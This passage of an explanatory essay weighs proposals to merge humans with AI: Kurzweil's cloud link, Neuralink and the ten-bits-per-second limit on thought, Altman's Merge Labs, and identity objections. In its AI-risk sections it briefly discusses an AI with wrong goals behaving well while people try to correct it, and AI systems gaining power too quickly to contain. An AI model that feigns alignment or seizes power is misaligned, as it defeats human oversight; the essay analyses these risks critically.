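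Hibbard also asked about Kurzweil's claim that no technical measure can hold back a greater intelligence. He wondered whether designers could avoid the problem by building AI that values human happiness and not its own freedom, since it would have no motive to get around such measures.

Together, the questions suggest that a separate AI could be safer than a merged one. Its designers can at least try to leave out rivalry and the desire for status, but a merged mind would inherit both from the person in it. The designers may well fail, since Sotala and Yampolskiy stress how hard it is to capture the complexity of human values in a machine. But if they succeeded, people would not need to merge with AI to be safe.

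Kurzweil does not appear to have answered Hibbard directly. The closest he comes to a reply is his call for the powers of AI to be widely distributed. The example of mobile phones partly supports him. Someone who buys a first smartphone today gets a current model, and people who merged late could likewise connect to the same cloud as those who merged early.

Cloud companies sell computing by quantity, so a rich person with a merged mind could rent a thousand times as much as their neighbours and think with all of it. Even the most expensive phone doesn't give its owner that much of an advantage. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) raise the possibility that only the wealthiest could afford enhancements, which would add an intellectual gap to the existing gap between rich and poor. They also imagine schools, employers or governments making certain implants compulsory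 and using them to track people.

Wide distribution would also leave people's competitive instincts unchanged. It might prevent a tyranny, but most people might still not want a society of a billion superhuman rivals. Greater intelligence would not by itself improve anyone's values, so some philosophers in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey would combine cognitive enhancement with moral enhancement, the use of technology to give people better motives. Somebody would then have to choose those motives, and Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that AI could reflect human values "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are".

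### Whether the merged person would still be you

The philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether a person who merged with AI would still exist afterwards. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, begins with essential properties, which a thing must have for as long as it exists. If an enhancement removed one of these, the person would die without knowing it, and the enhanced being would be someone else even if it had all the person's memories.

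Theories of personal identity differ on which properties are essential to a person. If people are essentially their brains and bodies, replacing the brain with electronics kills them. If they are essentially their memories and other psychological features, they could survive on different hardware as long as the overall configuration survived. Kurzweil holds a version of this psychological view, which Schneider calls patternism. He points out that the body constantly replaces its molecules, and compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years. On this view, a person can survive the gradual replacement of their parts, even by electronic ones.

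Schneider replies with a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. The scan succeeds, but Jake is still lying in the machine with the tumour, while the android leaves to live the life he wanted. Both have the same pattern and only one of them can be Jake, so having Jake's pattern cannot be enough to make someone Jake. Schneider suggests also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, which the android does not do.

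This objection is much more damaging to uploading than to a cloud link. A brain connected to remote computers stays where it is and nobody duplicates it, so the merged person would meet Schneider's extra requirement. Turner and Schneider's "Merge" case is harder. A customer buys enhancements that, over five years, gradually augment all of their mental functions and transfer them to the cloud. No single day looks like a death, but by the end the brain is no longer doing the thinking. Anyone who believes that people are essentially their brains has to conclude that the customer died along the way. Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" about which theory is right. For now, they prefer biological enhancements and advise against some invasive ones that replace the brain's own material.

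Kurzweil's stream analogy also doesn't fully support his case. A stream keeps its pattern as its water changes, but a merger that expanded the mind a millionfold would change the pattern itself. Growing up might be a better comparison, since children change enormously and few people think that the child dies. No one knows how far that comparison applies to a merger. In remarks that Fortune published in November 2026, Kurzweil said that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans", but that definition doesn't settle whether a particular person would survive the change.

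The objection matters less for AI risk than for the person deciding whether to merge. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a population of uploads could help guard against dangerous AI even if they were not conscious, or were not the same people as the originals. Merged minds could do the same. But if many people refused to merge for fear of dying, merged people would be a minority, which is the situation that worried Hibbard.

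### Why safe AI still has to come first

Sotala and Yampolskiy class Kurzweil's advice to spread good values among the proposals for integrating AI into society, and they are sceptical of that whole approach. Some AI systems might never adopt cooperative values in any environment, and a system with the wrong goals could behave well while people were trying to teach it better ones. Society would need strong enforcement to keep such systems from gaining power, and humans could not provide it for long without help from AI systems that already had the right values. Integration would also fail if a small group of AI systems gained power too quickly for anyone to respond. They conclude that it is better to concentrate on making AI safe in the first place.

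Sotala and Yampolskiy are more favorable to merging, which they list with regulation among the most promising proposals for the medium term. Most of their reasons, however, apply to uploading. Researchers could record an uploaded mind in full, edit any part of it without surgery and run it on faster hardware, while neurons would limit the speed of a partly biological mind. Even uploading would probably not be enough, because AGI might arrive first and would eventually overtake the uploads. Sotala and Yampolskiy think uploading could still narrow AI's early lead and so give people more time to develop safe systems. Kurzweil's merger might also give people some time, but only if the link between brain and AI were working before AI was far ahead.

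## The case for merging made by Musk and Altman

Elon Musk and Sam Altman each helped found companies that develop advanced AI, and each has also started a company to connect brains to computers. Their reasons for merging differ from Kurzweil's. Musk thinks people communicate with computers too slowly to stay involved with a superintelligence. Altman expects humans and AI to come into conflict if they remain separate species.

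### Musk's argument about speed

Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. He explained its long-term purpose to the podcaster Lex Fridman in August 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). He said a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day, while an AI might communicate at terabits per second. Even a benign AI, he said, would get bored waiting for people to finish a sentence, and would find it "like talking to a tree".

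Musk's figure is about right. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that English text carries roughly one bit per character, or five per word. At that rate, someone would have to speak or type about 17,000 words a day to average one bit per second. But that average includes sleep and all the hours when a person has nothing to tell a computer, and a faster link would not increase output during those hours.

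In Musk's account, the limbic system, an older part of the brain, supplies basic wants, and the much more intelligent cortex spends most of its effort satisfying them. Phones and laptops form a third layer that serves both. He thinks a superintelligence could become part of that third layer, with humans as its "source of will". Musk told Fridman that a much higher output rate would help to align AI with what people collectively want.

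The weakness in Musk's theory is that connection speed doesn't explain why the cortex serves the limbic system. The two evolved together in one body and can't separate. Phones and laptops serve their owners despite a very slow connection because engineers designed them to. An AI with aims of its own could receive a person's wishes at a megabit per second and still ignore them, so the theory depends on somebody solving alignment first. Musk hopes AI will share his interest in understanding the universe, which is the stated mission of his AI company, xAI.

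Musk made a more modest case when he presented Neuralink's device in 2019. According to *Wiring the Brain for AI*, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast link would give them "the option to go along for the ride". This may be a good reason to want an implant, but it assumes that the AI is safe.

Musk thought Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in about five years, but an AI communicating at a terabit per second would still be a million times faster. He also expected people with more bandwidth to become more verbose, much as programs grew larger when computers gained memory. He conceded that having to compress a thought may help people find what matters in it.

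### What Neuralink's implant does

The first recipient was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for *LIFE*, describes his operation in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The implant is the size of a quarter. It picks up electrical signals from nearby neurons and sends them wirelessly to a computer, where software infers the movement he intends and moves a cursor to match.

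Neuralink counted more than 30 participants on 25 November 2026, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The company had announced 21 on 28 January, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Participants use the implant to control computers, phones and robotic arms, and one man with ALS, a progressive nerve disease, uses his to type. It doesn't restore natural movement, sensation or speech. The implant remains experimental, but American regulators have now approved a pivotal trial, which could support a later application to sell it.

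In a 2024 progress update, Neuralink reported that Arbaugh's best cursor speed was 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. Musk told Fridman that this was twice the previous record, with only 10 to 15 percent of the electrodes working. Reaching a megabit per second would take a 125,000-fold increase.

Academic teams have comparable results. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decoded speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second. Constantin (2026) reported in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that a man with ALS used the university's implant on his own every day for two years and spoke through it with 99 percent accuracy. That is an enormous gain for someone who can't speak. But Musk's plan for AI needs implants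 that are much faster than ordinary speech and typing, and the fastest so far have only approached those speeds.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that no implant will get much further, because the slow part is the person's thinking. They measure a person's information rate by the number of different actions the person could have taken in a given time. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and choosing one of 1,000 possibilities takes about 10 bits. The fuller calculation starts from an expert who types 120 words a minute:

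2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

The last number is low because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Expert typists rely on this, and they slow down sharply when typing random characters.

Musk could reply that the typist's fingers are the bottleneck, and that this is the problem he wants to solve. Zheng and Meister test this with people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In one record performance, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. That is hardly faster than typing, even though the hands do almost nothing at that stage.

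Their other figures range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, and one measurement of speech in 17 languages gave 39. Ten bits per second is therefore a rough figure. Even 50 is 20,000 times slower than the megabit per second Musk hopes for.

Zheng and Meister call the belief that thought is much faster than speech "the Musk illusion". A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they all seem present at once, but the person has only one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through his own implant at about 10 bits per second and could use a telephone instead.

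Other neuroscientists have mostly accepted the measurements. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around the limit.

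Matt Angle gives the fullest defence of fast implants in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. His company, Paradromics, competes with Neuralink, so he has an obvious interest in the question. Angle points out that reading even a slow message can require a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He adds that people want to feel themselves moving a robotic arm, and that this experience involves far more information than the decision to move it. Both points justify implants with many electrodes, but they don't support Musk's argument about AI. Angle himself writes that the findings undermine the idea that slow input and output hold people back.

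A better defence of Musk is that an implant could pick up things a person never puts into words. In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), Musk gives the example of a bouquet someone pictures clearly but would need many words to describe. Zheng and Meister would probably answer that the mental picture has much less detail than it seems to. Even if they are wrong, Musk promises in the same interview that nobody will be able to read a person's thoughts without permission, because "you would have to will it". If each signal needs a deliberate decision, the link can go no faster than the person can decide. Software that read everything else in the brain might be much faster, but it would act on reactions the person had not chosen to express.

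A link might also raise the limit by adding to the part of the brain that sets it. But Zheng and Meister found no convincing proposal for what restricts people to one train of thought, so engineers don't yet know what they would have to extend.

The time people spend giving instructions may not matter much for AI risk, because one sentence can already set an AI agent to work for hours. Checking that work takes much longer than giving the instruction, and a faster output channel would not help with it.

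### Getting information into the brain

A merger also has to send information into the brain, and the evidence for that is weaker. Neuralink's active human trials read signals from the brain to control devices and decode words. The company's *Clinical Trials* page lists its vision implant, which would stimulate the visual cortex, as an upcoming trial after a preclinical study in a blind cat. Musk expects the first version to give low-resolution sight, though he thinks later ones could surpass the eye.

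Companies earlier tried to restore sight in some kinds of blindness where the light-sensitive cells die but the optic nerve survives. They placed electrodes in the eye and drove them with a video camera. According to Zheng and Meister, every recipient remained legally blind after decades of effort. The main companies went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. A healthy optic nerve has about a million fibres and can carry up to 100 megabits per second, and an array of electrodes cannot come close to reproducing that.

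Vision is probably an easier case than knowledge, because scientists know what signals the eye sends. In the Wait But Why article, the writer Ramez Naam distinguishes four levels of access to the cloud. At the first, the answer to a question appears as text in the mind's eye. At the second, the person knows the answer a moment later. At the third, the cloud feels like the person's own memory. At the fourth, a person could download *Moby Dick* and understand it as if they had read it. Naam thinks the fourth level will take a very long time, if it ever arrives. Kurzweil's merger would need something like that fourth level, and Neuralink has not yet begun its human trial of artificial sight.

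In Musk's theory of will, people would supply the wants and AI the intelligence. The theory leaves out the danger that, if the merger succeeded, an AI that could write to the brain might change what people want.

### Altman's essay and Merge Labs

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for merging in a short 2017 essay, *The Merge*. He wrote that the merge had already begun, since phones told people what to do and social media feeds determined how they felt. He said it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so everyone should want a single team whose members care about each other's wellbeing. Without a merge, humans might serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, the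 small program that starts a larger one, and then fade away.

Altman's examples count against his conclusion. He describes algorithms that pursue their creators' goals and says he found them very hard to resist. If this is an early form of merging, it has made people easier to control without making anyone's interests more alike. He also wants every member of the team to care about the others, but developers would have to build that care into an AI whether or not anyone had an electrode in their head, and friendship with a chatbot wouldn't guarantee it.

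In January 2026, Altman became a co-founder of Merge Labs, a company named after the idea. It raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (Gülen, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the largest investor and that the deal valued the company at $850 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) said that OpenAI would also collaborate on AI models for the research, and that Altman was a co-founder "in a personal capacity". Because Altman also runs OpenAI, its investment is poor evidence of independent confidence in the technology.

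Merge Labs hopes to avoid pushing electrodes into brain tissue. It plans to get special proteins into neurons that would make the cells' activity easier to detect with ultrasound. Electrodes in current implants reach a few millimetres into the brain, while ultrasound can pass through many centimetres and resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre. A cube that size contains dozens of neurons, so the proteins would have to provide much of the precision that ultrasound lacks. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, followed by an external one.

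Most of this does not yet exist in a form doctors could use. The founders haven't said how the proteins would reach the neurons. Core Memory assumes gene therapy, but no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years. He says he wants the device to make advanced AI meaningful to people and widen their experience, which is a different aim from preventing a conflict between species.

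Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would be allowed to join. Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not to replace them. Torres contrasts this with Altman's remark ten years earlier that he would love to upload his brain to the cloud. Torres regards uploaded minds as a new species, because they would have no bodies and could share memories, and predicts that the rich would keep everyone else out. That prediction is speculative, and an ultrasound device is a long way from uploading. But if Torres is right about the new species, uploading would recreate the division that Altman's merge is supposed to prevent.

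### Altman's call for limits

Altman now wants limits on AI before people merge with it. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said governments would need to limit how far AI's intelligence can exceed people's, so that people can still understand it and predict the future reasonably well. He also wanted limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, because he was not very confident that unrestricted self-improvement would go well for people. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman found this hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

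In 2017 he had written that the development of AI probably could not be stopped, and he put his hopes in a merge. He has not entirely dropped the idea of human enhancement, since he said the limit on AI need not last forever "because I think people will get smarter". Holding AI back until people catch up is much safer than building superintelligence and hoping that a brain link arrives in time.

His proposal would have a problem if merging made people smarter. Suppose the law allowed AI to be twice as capable as a person, and a brain link to AI then doubled what people could do. The limit on AI would double too, even though nobody's own understanding had improved. Regulators would have to measure what people can understand for themselves, which might be very difficult after a close merger.

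### A model of keeping up with AI

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, asks whether augmented people could keep pace with AI. The paper uses a mathematical model, with no experimental data, to compare a brain-computer link, brain organoids (pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells), and a combination of the two.

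Let B be the brain's processing capacity and F the flow of information between the brain and the machine. Kitamura assumes that any thinking that determines whether a person has really consented to something must take place in that person's brain. The capacity for consent, C, then depends on B and F and rises with both. But the brain has to handle everything that passes through the link, so F cannot exceed B:

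C = g(B, F) ≤ g(B, B).

The brain sets a ceiling on C, however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially. At first an ordinary brain can keep up. Once AI overtakes it, people need a computer link, organoids or both, depending on their preferences and how much risk they will accept. Eventually AI passes the ceiling, and a computer link alone is no longer enough.

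The ceiling applies only to what the person can truly decide. The model sets no limit on the machine's capacity, so a merged mind could solve problems as well as any AI while its human owner consented to a shrinking share of what it did. If Zheng and Meister are right about conscious thought, F is far smaller than B and the ceiling is even lower. Kurzweil would presumably reject the assumption about consent, since he counts the nonbiological part as the person too, and the model can't settle that disagreement.

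Organoids would raise the limit on the brain's capacity by adding living tissue, but Kitamura assumes that the risk to a person's identity grows with the amount added. The paper therefore favours combining organoids with a machine, which needs less tissue than organoids alone for the same total capacity because the machine supplies the rest. But if the goal is for people to make their own decisions, the machine's share does not count, and the combination would probably need nearly as much tissue as organoids alone. The amount of tissue would also have to keep increasing for as long as AI improved, and the risk to identity would increase with it.

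Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how quickly each technology could develop. That speed may matter most in practice, because AI is already improving rapidly while connecting organoids to a human brain remains a problem for future research.

### Kurzweil, Musk and Altman compared

All three men want something in addition to the merger, and Kurzweil is the clearest that it comes first.

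| | Kurzweil | Musk | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | AI that people cannot contain; misuse of powerful technologies | AI that outpaces people and loses touch with what they want | Conflict between two species; more recently, AI that people cannot understand or control |
| Kind of link | Nanobots connecting the neocortex to the cloud | Electrodes in the brain | Anything from chatbots to implants; Merge Labs is working on ultrasound and proteins |
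| Timing | Late 2030s, with the Singularity in 2045 | Perhaps a megabit per second by 2029; augmenting healthy people only after years of medical use | Already under way in 2017; Merge Labs' device is probably many years off |
| How merging would reduce the risk | AI becomes part of people and reflects their values | A faster link keeps AI coupled to human will | Humans and AI become one team |
| What else is needed | Better governance and institutions above all, plus alignment research | AI that shares an interest in understanding the universe | Worldwide coordination; limits on AI's lead over people and on self-improvement |
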